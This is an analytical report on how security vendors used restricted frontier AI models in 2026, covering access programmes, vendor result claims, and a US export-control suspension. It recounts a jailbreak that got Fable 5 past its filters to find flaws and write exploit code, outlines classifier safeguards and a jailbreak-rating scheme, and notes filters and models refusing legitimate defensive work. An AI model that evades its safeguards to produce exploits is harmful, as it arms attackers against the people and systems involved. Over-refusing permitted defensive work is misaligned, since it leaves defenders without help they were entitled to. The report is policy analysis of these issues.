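Frontier AI Defense, launched on April 17, is a three-part managed service from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' consulting and threat research arm. *Introducing Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense* (Palo Alto Networks, 2026) describes the three parts.

Consultants first use AI models to look for weaknesses in the customer's code, applications, cloud systems and user accounts. They also look for ways an attacker could combine these weaknesses. For instance, two medium-severity flaws and a minor one can together create a critical attack path. The consultants check which attack paths would work in practice and give the customer a ranked list with recommended fixes. They then compare the customer's defences with those it would need against faster, automated attacks, and write a plan. Finally, they help the customer carry it out.

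On April 30 the company added Claude Security, which runs on Opus 4.7, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Enhancing AI-Driven Defense with Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.7* (2026). A user selects code to scan. The model traces how data moves between files, and a separate process re-examines each suspected flaw before anyone sees it. The results include a confidence rating, the likely impact, steps to reproduce the flaw and instructions for a patch.

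Customers can ask the consultants for anything, but the consultants decide what to send to the model and what to pass back. This makes the service more flexible than Red Agent and requires more trust in the vendor's staff. Palo Alto Networks describes its automated workflows as "backed by human oversight" but doesn't specify which actions need a person's approval. The service has never depended on a single model, and since August it has also used OpenAI's.

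CrowdStrike sells a similar service. According to *Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience Service*, the company's attack specialists confirm which of the model's findings are real, and the customer's developers or a consulting firm then make the fixes.

#### CrowdStrike's Falcon platform and AgentWorks

CrowdStrike (2026) announced on April 30 that it was adding Opus 4.7 to three parts of Falcon, its main security platform. The model would give Falcon Exposure Management, which finds and ranks weaknesses, another way to find them. Customers could also include Opus in their workflows in Charlotte Agentic SOAR, which automates responses to attacks, and build their own agents on it in AgentWorks. Part of the announcement described plans, and CrowdStrike warned customers not to base purchases on unreleased features.

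AgentWorks, which CrowdStrike opened to outside partners in March, gives the customer the most freedom. According to CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI AgentWorks*, a user describes the agent's job in ordinary language, chooses a model, and defines the agent's inputs, outputs and permitted actions. In a demonstration, CrowdStrike builds one agent that reviews recent security alerts and emails managers a summary, and another that drafts new rules for detecting attacks.

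The customer also decides which data the agent can read, which actions it can take alone and which must wait for an analyst. Falcon logs every run, and administrators can cap spending. When the agent runs as part of a larger workflow, its actions pass through what CrowdStrike's *How Charlotte AI AgentWorks Fuels Security's Agentic Ecosystem* (2026) calls "authorization checks".

This is nearly direct access, since the user's words become the model's instructions and the user defines the reply. CrowdStrike's controls limit which tools and data an agent can reach, which reduces the harm if the agent makes a mistake. They would do less about a user who asks the model to write an exploit. Stopping that request depends largely on the model's trained refusals and filters. This matters little with a public model, because the same user could put the request to Claude directly. But a vendor that offered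 a restricted model in the same way would extend access to everyone at the customer who could build an agent.

AgentWorks also lets customers use a model under their own agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI. When customers use CrowdStrike's arrangement instead, the model developer may know only that the request came from CrowdStrike. OpenAI had raised this problem in April about access through other companies' platforms.

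### The published results

Anthropic's *How our partners are putting Opus to work for cybersecurity* (May 21, 2026) includes three notable results. Wiz's came from customers' live systems, while Palo Alto Networks' and Accenture's came from internal work. All three are the vendors' own figures, presented without outside verification.

#### Wiz: customers' live systems

Wiz reported scanning more than 150,000 live web applications and APIs a week for hundreds of customers and finding more than 3,000 high or critical risks. The scans used over 115 billion tokens a week, or roughly 770,000 per application or API. At Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview of $25 per million input tokens, that volume would cost at least $2.9 million a week before discounts. Testing on this scale therefore depends on a fairly cheap model.

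The weekly number may include repeats. Wiz's *Introducing the Red Agent POV Series* gives a separate one-month count, covering about 1,000 customer environments, of 17,000 unique findings, of which 5,500 were high or critical. At 3,000 a week, a month would produce about 13,000. The two counts may cover different periods, or the weekly scans may find the same unfixed flaws again.

Wiz claims that, after extensive testing, Red Agent produces "0 false positives". A low rate is plausible because the agent reports a flaw only after carrying out the attack, whereas a tool that only reads code cannot confirm that an attack would work. But Wiz does not define a false positive, or say who checked the findings or how many they checked. A finding could also be real but have the wrong severity rating, as many of Mythos Preview's did.

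The number of checks matters a great deal. Suppose the true share of false findings is *p*, and reviewers check *n* randomly chosen findings. The chance that they see no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that would be reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 checks with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 30 false alarms among 3,000 findings a week. After 3,000 checks with no errors, it could be as high as 0.1%, or three false alarms a week. Zero errors is weak evidence of a low rate when the number of checks is unknown. The error rate also doesn't measure how many flaws Red Agent missed, which Wiz did not report and which would be hard to count on live systems.

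There is better evidence that the tool finds flaws customers did not know about. Wiz later reported that 70% of the organisations that switched on Red Agent discovered a high or critical flaw they had been unaware of. Emil Vaagland, head of product security at Vend, said the tool had caught critical authorisation flaws that traditional testing and the company's own bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders to report flaws) had missed. Vaagland is a named customer describing a specific benefit, though Wiz chose the quotation.

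#### Palo Alto Networks: internal tests

Anthropic's post credits Opus with helping Palo Alto Networks complete the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Palo Alto Networks first made that comparison on April 17 in its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), which describes early tests of Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and of OpenAI's models through Trusted Access for Cyber, but does not mention Opus. By May 7, the company had repeated the comparison in *A New Era of Security* (2026), adding a claim of "broader coverage" and a list of models that included Opus 4.7. It has not separated the results by model, so the figure is weak evidence for Opus and may mostly reflect restricted models.

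The comparison also lacks a baseline. The company did not say how many testers a normal year involves, or whether it was comparing hours worked, systems tested or flaws found. It said that hundreds of its best security engineers had been assessing the models. If 200 of them had worked full time for three weeks, they would have put in 600 weeks of work, or more than eleven years, so the models could have shortened the calendar time without saving any labour. The engineers may have worked far fewer hours, but nobody can calculate the saving without knowing how many.

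#### Accenture: its own infrastructure

Accenture used Cyber.AI, its platform built on Claude, to test its own 1,600 applications and more than 500,000 APIs. Security testing coverage rose from about 10% to over 80%, and scan times fell from 3–5 days to under an hour. Accenture (2026) first published these figures on March 25, before Opus 4.7 was available, and did not specify the version of Claude.

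If coverage means the share of applications tested at all, the number tested rose from about 160 to at least 1,280. That would be a real gain, because flaws in untested applications go undetected. But Accenture did not define coverage or say how thorough each test was, and a quick scan of 1,280 applications could find fewer flaws than a careful examination of 160. It reported a "dramatic reduction" in its backlog of critical flaws without giving a number. Cyber.AI also combines Claude with Accenture's own library of agents, and there was no comparison with the same system running on another model.

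#### Protection before a patch

TrendAI used Opus to help find flaws and then protect customers by virtual patching, which blocks attempts to exploit a flaw while the software stays unpatched. This could help organisations that cannot patch quickly. According to Anthropic's post, the protection can arrive up to 96 days before the software maker's patch. Anthropic did not give an average or say how much of that lead came from using Opus.

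### The Compliance API: monitoring the customer's use of Claude

On the same day as its post about partner results, Anthropic announced a different kind of partnership with many of the same vendors. *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) introduced 28 integrations with Anthropic's Compliance API, and the number later passed 100. The current list includes CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Wiz. In these integrations, the vendor monitors how a customer's employees use Claude, much as it might monitor their email, rather than using Claude to power its own product.

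The customer switches on the API and connects its security software. For organisations on the Claude Enterprise plan, the software can then retrieve employees' chats, uploaded files and projects. It can also retrieve a log of events such as logins and changes to settings. Each entry for a user's action can include an email address and an IP address, which may help reveal a stolen account.

CrowdStrike feeds this information into the part of Falcon that collects security logs (CrowdStrike, 2026). An analyst could notice, for example, that an employee's unusual use of Claude coincided with a suspicious login or a large transfer of data, and Falcon could start an automated response.

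Resilient Cyber contrasted these integrations with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic helped the vendors. With the Compliance API, the vendor supplies the oversight, which helps Anthropic's business because regulated companies need such controls before they can adopt Claude. Red Agent and the other products built on Opus are a third arrangement, in which the vendor uses the model to do security work for someone else.

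The Compliance API provides records after the event, as Anthropic's *Compliance API* explains. A separate feature, inference hooks, first sends each prompt to the customer's security server, which can block it.

The API would not show a Wiz customer what Red Agent sends to Opus, because it covers the customer's own Claude accounts and Red Agent's requests go through Wiz. Even a company that builds its own software on the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers, gets only the event log. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* confirms that the API does not provide prompts and replies from the platform. A customer who wants to know what a vendor's product sent to the model has to rely on the records the vendor keeps and chooses to share.

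## June and July 2026: who decides which vendors have access

On June 9, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had filters to keep it from advanced security work. Claude Mythos 5, without those filters, went to members of Project Glasswing. Three days later, Anthropic switched both off in response to a US government order. Developers had largely decided for themselves which security vendors could use their strongest models, but from June the government also had a say.

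### One model, two sets of rules

Anthropic explained at launch that the two versions differ mainly in the classifiers around the model. When a classifier on Fable 5 detects a request about cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable public model, answers instead, and the user is notified. The same happens with requests about biology and chemistry, and with apparent attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Glasswing members, so their requests reached the stronger model.

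Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both versions, 60% less than for Mythos Preview. Security vendors could get the unfiltered version only with Anthropic's approval, not by paying more.

Anthropic reported that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about hacking. Almost all requests from a vendor's product for finding security flaws would involve hacking, so much of the work it sent to Fable 5 would have gone to Opus 4.8.

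The arrangement depends on the filters working. In Anthropic's tests, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to bypass them. Outside researchers did try, in more than 1,000 hours of testing that offered rewards, and found no "universal jailbreak" (a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour). The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test.

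Anthropic didn't expect any model to resist every jailbreak, so it set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. Someone who got slightly past the filters would then reach only other harmless material. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. As a result, the filters also block reasonable requests from legitimate users, including defenders.

### The suspension of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the letter. Under its terms, Anthropic needed a licence before giving the Mythos or Fable models to any "foreign person" anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties for failing to comply. Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction.

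The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that its other models would stay available. Some companies also kept an older version of Mythos. Cisco and the security consultancy Dragos confirmed that they still had it, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

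Access came back in stages:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Released to the public | Released to Glasswing members |
| June 12 | Off for all users | Off for all users |
| June 26 | Still off | Government drops the licence requirement for listed organisations |
| June 30 | Government lifts the controls | Government lifts the controls; a set of US organisations already has access again |
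| July 1 | Returns worldwide | Other Glasswing members still depend on talks between Anthropic and the government |

The June 26 letter exempted organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put the number of organisations at around 100.

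Other accounts differ on the dates and the extent of the reversal. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, places the two letters a week apart, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) withdrew an early report that Fable 5 had returned around June 18. S&P Global (2026) described the reversal as partial, which fits the June 26 letter but not the lifting of controls four days later. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, and even the first approved users of Mythos 5 had no access to that model for two weeks.

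#### The legal basis

The government used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence. Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

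According to Mayer Brown, this was the first time the government had treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its code or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), as a controlled technology. The firm also considered it new to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the same agency had concluded that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the agency power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the agency already had that power.

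Legion LegalTech, a legal software company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's authority. The government lifted the controls a week later.

#### What prompted the order

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

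Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the result had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said they involved prompts meant for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Amazon's method got around Fable 5's filters, which Mythos 5 users didn't have, but the order still covered both versions. Axios also reported that officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos, which could explain the order's scope.

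The government's case is harder to assess because it published so little. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does that kind of assessment. On June 30, Anthropic had reported that researchers at the same centre had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to see how weak safeguards could have justified the order.

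Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said the law didn't require them to. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked who would decide on restoring access and by what criteria. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

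Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, at the cost of interrupting more ordinary coding work. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks. A jailbreak would get a score for each of four things:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to use
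- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. It would probably score higher on ease of use, because it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. With shared ratings, Anthropic and the government could have argued about specific scores in June. But the ratings wouldn't bind the government, and the companies drafting them would be rating their own products.

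### What a vendor loses when a model disappears

A security product built on one model depends on that model much as it depends on a database. cloudmagazin (2026), a trade publication, pointed out that companies rarely plan for losing a model in this way. On June 12, nobody could say whether the models would be back in a week or a year, whereas an engineer can usually estimate how long a hardware repair will take.

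The order did limited practical damage because the models were only three days old, and few vendors could have rebuilt a product around them in that time. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, explained in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that many Glasswing members were still using Mythos to find flaws and test defensive methods. The same order could do much more harm a year later if hospitals were relying on products built on such a model.

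The quickest of a vendor's three main fallbacks is usually to switch to an older model from the same developer. Opus 4.8 was available throughout the suspension, but it was less capable.

A vendor can also use another developer's model, as Palo Alto Networks does in its Unit 42 service. If that model is restricted, the vendor needs the developer's approval in advance because vetting takes time. Even then, the same government can affect both suppliers. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who they were.

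The third fallback is an open-weight model, which the vendor can download and run on its own computers. No developer can switch it off, though it may be much less capable than the best restricted models.

Each time a vendor switches models, it also has to measure again how many flaws its product finds and how many of its warnings are wrong. CrowdStrike's tests had shown how much the false alarm rate depends on the software around the model, and software tuned for one model may not work as well with another. Customers need to know about the switch too, because when a weaker model scans a system and finds nothing, the report can look just like a clean result from the stronger one.

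The restrictions also affected vendors with foreign staff or customers. Gloster warned that a broad restriction could split security teams, since many rely on engineers who are not US citizens. The letter of June 26 exempted the foreign employees of approved organisations. It was less clear whether a vendor could send results to a foreign customer. Mayer Brown noted that, on a broad reading of the first letter, a company might need a licence if foreign customers received a model's output over the internet. On that reading, even an output-only integration could count as an export. The government lifted the controls without settling the question.

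### The gatekeeper objection

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, published in the week of the Fable 5 launch, argues that access to models has become a source of competitive advantage in security, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Anthropic and OpenAI control that access, so they can influence which security firms succeed. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. In August, The Stack described a "segregated market", in which only vendors that OpenAI favours can sell features based on its best security models, and their customers probably can't get those models themselves.

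How much access matters depends on how far ahead the restricted models are. SC Media reported that more than 100 security leaders signed an open letter against the June order, arguing that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If they are right, a vendor without access loses fairly little, but the case for restricting the models is also weaker. If Anthropic is right that Mythos 5 was better at this work than any other model, the restriction is easier to justify, but an excluded vendor loses more. A developer therefore can't easily claim both that its model is too powerful to release and that competing vendors can manage without it.

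#### Admission, refusals and appeals

Anthropic picked the first Glasswing members itself. It required later members to meet security standards that it didn't publish with the announcement. OpenAI's process was more open from the start, but some applicants have complained about how the company handles refusals.

In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, an applicant was told in a reply that the scheme does not support retries or appeals. The applicant objected that the web page had told them to try again, and that they had done so four or five times with the same result. They found Anthropic's process clearer. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, an applicant had passed the outside identity check but failed OpenAI's verification. Support staff repeatedly said they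 could not override the result or give further reasons.

These two people's reports may not be typical, and both concern individuals, whereas a large vendor can talk to an OpenAI representative. But they illustrate a weakness, because without reasons or an appeal, an applicant can't tell whether OpenAI judged them a risk or its software made a mistake.

A developer has some grounds for keeping its reasons private, because an attacker could use a detailed explanation to pass next time. The developer could still correct factual errors or have a second person review the case without revealing how it detects fraud.

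For a vendor, approval also has marketing value. Cycode, which sells tools for securing software development, announced its admission to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program in a post describing its "verified access" to Claude's dual-use capabilities. A customer comparing two similar products may take approval as a sign of quality, even though the programme vets the model's users, not their products.

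#### Developers that sell rival products

Claude Security competes with some of the vendors that apply to Anthropic for access. In June it ran on Opus 4.8, a model that any vendor could buy. By late November it ran on Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's page for that model, while competing vendors needed Anthropic's approval to use the same model. Anthropic could therefore gain by rejecting a competitor's application or delaying the decision.

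Anthropic's 30-day retention of Mythos traffic creates another conflict, because a security vendor's traffic can show Anthropic, a competitor, how the vendor's product works. The retention also applies when customers use the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic has promised to use the data only for safety, and it logs each time an employee looks at it. These protections are sensible, but vendors have to trust Anthropic to follow its own rules.

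None of this shows that Anthropic has treated a competitor unfairly. Two of its competitors, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, were among the first Glasswing members. The concern is mainly about smaller firms, which have less to offer a developer and get less attention if it turns them down.

#### The government as a second gatekeeper

The June suspension complicated the objection, because developers were no longer the only ones choosing which vendors had access. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary system in which developers can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to pick "trusted partners" for early access. The system is less voluntary than it looks on paper, since Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't take part.

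Government involvement could make selection more accountable, since Congress and the courts can question officials more easily than they can question a private company about its customers. In June it mostly didn't have that effect, because the government acted through private letters and could change the list of approved organisations whenever it liked. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, expected companies to spend their time pleasing regulators instead of building better tools.

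### The developers' reply, tested against the record

Developers first point to the risk of misuse. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic gave this reason for holding back Mythos-class models in the spring. This risk is a strong reason to check who uses an unfiltered model, but it does not justify denying applicants an appeal or letting the company that checks them also compete with them.

Limited vetting capacity also accounts for some of the delay. Someone has to examine each organisation and its security, and admitting thousands at once would mean checking them less carefully. This explanation becomes less convincing as time passes, since a company that earns money from these models can hire more people to vet applicants.

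The developers also promised to widen access, and by December they had mostly done so. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months. At the June 9 launch, Anthropic promised a wider programme in which security organisations could apply "in a more systematic manner". In August, Anthropic said broader access to its Opus and Sonnet models would come within weeks, with Mythos-class access to follow. On October 6 it opened a three-tier version of the Cyber Verification Program that included Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into a tier called Specialized Access.

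The new programme came 17 weeks after the promise in June, and the suspension can explain only part of that time. By late November, a security team could apply to use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest cyber model, instead of waiting for an invitation. This is an improvement on April, when a vendor that Anthropic hadn't chosen could do little but lobby. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many applicants it refuses or why.

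OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to essential services, 100 times the $10 million in credits it set aside for defenders in February and ten times what Anthropic pledged for Glasswing. Money on this scale could do a lot for organisations such as hospitals and water utilities, but it does less to address the gatekeeper objection, because a vendor that OpenAI turns down gains nothing from it. If the money mostly pays for OpenAI's own models, or for products from vendors OpenAI has approved, it could strengthen those vendors' position. A fair test would be how many serious flaws the recipients fix and whether they could choose their own supplier.

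### Access by country

Governments outside the United States had trouble getting access well before the June order. In the spring, OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model, but Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it.

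Anthropic then offered ENISA access, and by early June the two sides were discussing how to make that access secure, according to Agence Europe. The export controls came before ENISA had confirmed an agreement. heise online, citing Bloomberg, lists ENISA among the Glasswing participants that lost access, but ENISA may have lost only an offer of access.

On September 10, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). ENISA already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. It was also testing OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). The confirmation came five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and about five weeks after the AI Office's new powers took effect. The timing suggests that these powers may have helped ENISA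 get access, although the talks had begun months earlier.

ENISA's access lets EU officials judge the risks for themselves, but it doesn't give European security vendors a model to build on. A European hospital would still depend on a vendor that an American company had approved.

The June order showed that such access can disappear overnight for reasons unrelated to the country that loses it. This is a particular worry for middle powers, which have substantial economies but no frontier developer of their own. They can negotiate with Anthropic or OpenAI, but the US government can override the result. American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. A foreign engineer at one of them could use it again while a Glasswing member in that engineer's home country was still waiting. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Cyber Security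 News, 2026).

### The open-weight alternative

The Open Secure AI Alliance offers defenders an alternative based on open-weight models. A vendor that runs such a model itself doesn't need a developer's permission and can keep its customers' code on its own computers. A foreign government can't switch the model off, which makes the approach attractive to middle powers and to vendors that want a fallback.

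Anthropic's tests suggest that open models can already do some of the work. Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon case and wrote the same exploit code. But much smaller models could write that code too, so the test doesn't show that Kimi comes close to Mythos 5 on hard problems. If open models trail the best models by about eight months, as Ee and Kraprayoon estimated, a vendor relying on them would have roughly last year's capabilities. That may be enough to find common flaws, but it is less likely to be enough against attackers with newer models.

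The drawback is that attackers can download the same model. Its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights and some technical skill can undo this with further training. People who run the model privately can also leave out any filters, and the developer can't monitor their use or cut off their access, because they have their own copies. The alliance could vet its own members carefully, but it would have no control over anyone else who downloads the weights.

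## August 2026: OpenAI lets partners sell services run on restricted models

On August 10, 2026, OpenAI announced that approved security firms could build its cyber-trained models into the products and services they sell. Before that, firms such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks had used OpenAI's restricted models mainly on their own software or in trials. The arrangement is part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cyber defence models, tools and access schemes.

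### From partner programme to Defense Network

OpenAI had opened a partner programme on June 22, the day it released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026), the company said its models now found flaws faster than defenders could fix them, leaving security teams with a backlog of reports. Security vendors and consultancies were an obvious choice to help clear it because they already help customers fix flaws.

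Under the limited June terms, partners could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber in their products and services, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. This was the general model with fewer blocks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber stayed in a separate limited release. Some partners had not yet decided how to use the general model. Akamai, which delivers and protects web traffic, said in a comment published on OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* that it was looking forward to evaluating possible uses.

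The August expansion offered partners two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and Red included the cyber-trained models. OpenAI named 16 partners, of which nine were consultancies and service firms, including IBM, KPMG and NCC Group, and seven were technology companies, including Fortinet and Sophos. Axios pointed out that the expansion came just after OpenAI had delayed another model, Astra, because Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

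By September 3 the partners had been renamed the Daybreak Defense Network. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported more than 35 partner products and services, and 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces using Daybreak. Firms selling to others were therefore probably a small share of Daybreak's users.

In early December, the network's page described how 16 partners were using the models, but not all of these uses were products that customers could already buy. Cisco was still "validating" Blue and Red in tools that check add-ons for AI agents, and TrustedSec had announced only plans in October. Cisco's is the only entry that names an access level. Most of the others refer to "GPT cyber models", so customers can't tell from those entries how permissive a product's model is.

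### Two routes, four steps

A firm can join through a product integration or a managed service. CrowdStrike's entry on the OpenAI page is an integration in which its cloud security product uses the models to assess risks and suggest fixes. SentinelOne's is a managed service in which its experts use the models to examine code, malware and evidence of a break-in. Some offerings combine the two. Sophos Managed Risk uses the models to check whether an attacker could exploit a weakness, and its analysts review the proposed fixes.

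OpenAI calls the steps Apply, Connect, Build and Launch. A firm fills in a form, and OpenAI contacts the firm if its proposed work is a good fit. The firm then builds and tests its product or service, including the safeguards, with help from OpenAI's engineers before offering it to customers.

OpenAI doesn't explain on the page what counts as a good fit, and it warns that applicants may get neither access nor a launch date. Most of the protection for customers has to come from the build step, when the partner decides which requests its product can send to the model and what it will show the user. The page doesn't mention an outside test or a minimum standard for products before launch. OpenAI also sells its own tool for authorised security assessments, so some partners will be showing their designs to a competitor.

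In its help pages, OpenAI forbids users with ordinary approval to resell Daybreak, embed it in a product or use it in work for outside customers. It directs firms that want to do any of these things to the partner programme.

The rule is less clear for penetration testers. Ordinary users may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, and most of a testing firm's work is of this kind. But OpenAI also limits ordinary approval to internal use and rules out "customer-facing workflows". A consultant who uses the model privately to prepare a client's test could comply with the first rule but break the second. A firm in this position would be safer applying as a partner.

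### Access stays with the partner

The programme's main rule is that access to the model stays with the approved partner and "is not transferred directly to the customer", as OpenAI put it in August. This spares OpenAI from vetting every customer. A consultancy with 500 clients needs one approval, and OpenAI has one organisation to question if something goes wrong. But all 500 clients depend on that approval, so if OpenAI suspends the partner over one engagement, the other clients may lose the service too.

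The word "directly" is ambiguous. A vendor could add a chat box to its product and pass whatever the customer types to the model. The vendor would still hold the account, but the customer could steer the model. OpenAI seems to rule this out by describing integrations as "bounded product workflows and curated outputs", but it doesn't define either phrase, so the limits depend on what OpenAI and the partner agree during the build step. Those limits will determine how much protection the customer's lack of access provides.

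The rule also doesn't prevent customers from having their own access. A bank could hire a partner to test its network and separately apply for Daybreak Blue for its own security team. The bank would have to meet OpenAI's conditions itself, and it couldn't use that approval to offer services to others.

The rule makes it harder for a customer without its own access to check the partner's work. If a report lists no serious flaws in a payment system, the model may have examined the system thoroughly and found none, it may have refused part of the task, or the consultants may never have pointed it at that system. The customer can't repeat the analysis to find out, so it needs the partner to record what it tested and where the model refused.

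### How Blue and Red work

Daybreak Blue removes filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model is still trained to refuse some work, and OpenAI gives penetration tests of live systems as an example. Daybreak Red deals with those refusals by offering GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI also trained to do better at tasks such as finding unknown flaws and combining several exploits into one attack.

In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user asks for a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Websites use cookies to remember who has logged in, so a thief with someone's cookies may be able to get into their accounts. Sol refuses with or without its filters, and so does GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber begins to explain a method. In the published request, the user doesn't say whose computer it is or whether the owner has agreed. With GPT-5.6-Cyber,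 OpenAI has to rely mostly on approving the right people.

OpenAI's descriptions of Blue don't quite agree. In one part of the August post, OpenAI says that Blue provides "safeguards tailored to authorized defensive security work", and in another that it removes the system-level guardrails. The troubleshooting page supports the first description, since OpenAI warns there that filters may still block, slow or reroute a request after approval. Blue evidently removes many of the cyber filters but not every check outside the model.

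According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, a document on the safety of the general model, the safeguards are meant to make large-scale malicious use harder while allowing everyday security work. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks. Approved Blue users don't need a jailbreak to avoid the filters that Blue removes, so much of the protection against misuse by them comes from the application process instead.

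### What the completion rates measure

In OpenAI's August test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its filters on and 2.0% with Blue, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The half-point difference for Sol probably understates what the filters can do, because Sol refused or otherwise failed to complete 98% of the requests without them, which left little to block. The filters stopped about a quarter of the 2.0% that Sol would have completed. The test doesn't show how many requests they would stop around GPT-5.6-Cyber, which attempts nearly everything. If they again stopped a quarter, its completion rate would fall by about 24 points, from 95% to about 71%.

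The two cyber models are easier to compare. The share of uncompleted requests fell from 42.7% with GPT-5.5-Cyber to 5.0% with the newer model. OpenAI says it was responding to researchers who kept running into refusals with GPT-5.5-Cyber. The difference would matter to a partner that charges by the day, because its consultants have to do much of the work themselves when a model declines two requests in five.

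However, the test measures only how often a model complies with requests, so a model that helped anyone with anything would score 100%. OpenAI doesn't report how many requests it used, whether the resulting code worked, or how often GPT-5.6-Cyber declines requests it should decline. To judge whether the new model is safer or only more compliant, outsiders would need a second test with requests that clearly go beyond what a system's owner has allowed.

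GPT-5.6-Cyber had mixed results on tests of skill. It did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. But on a harder test, in which models had to develop a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine into a full exploit, Sol with Blue did best within the standard limit of 300 turns. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported, contrary to OpenAI's findings, that the new model had beaten OpenAI's others at every task. A partner with access to both levels may sometimes get better work from the less permissive one.

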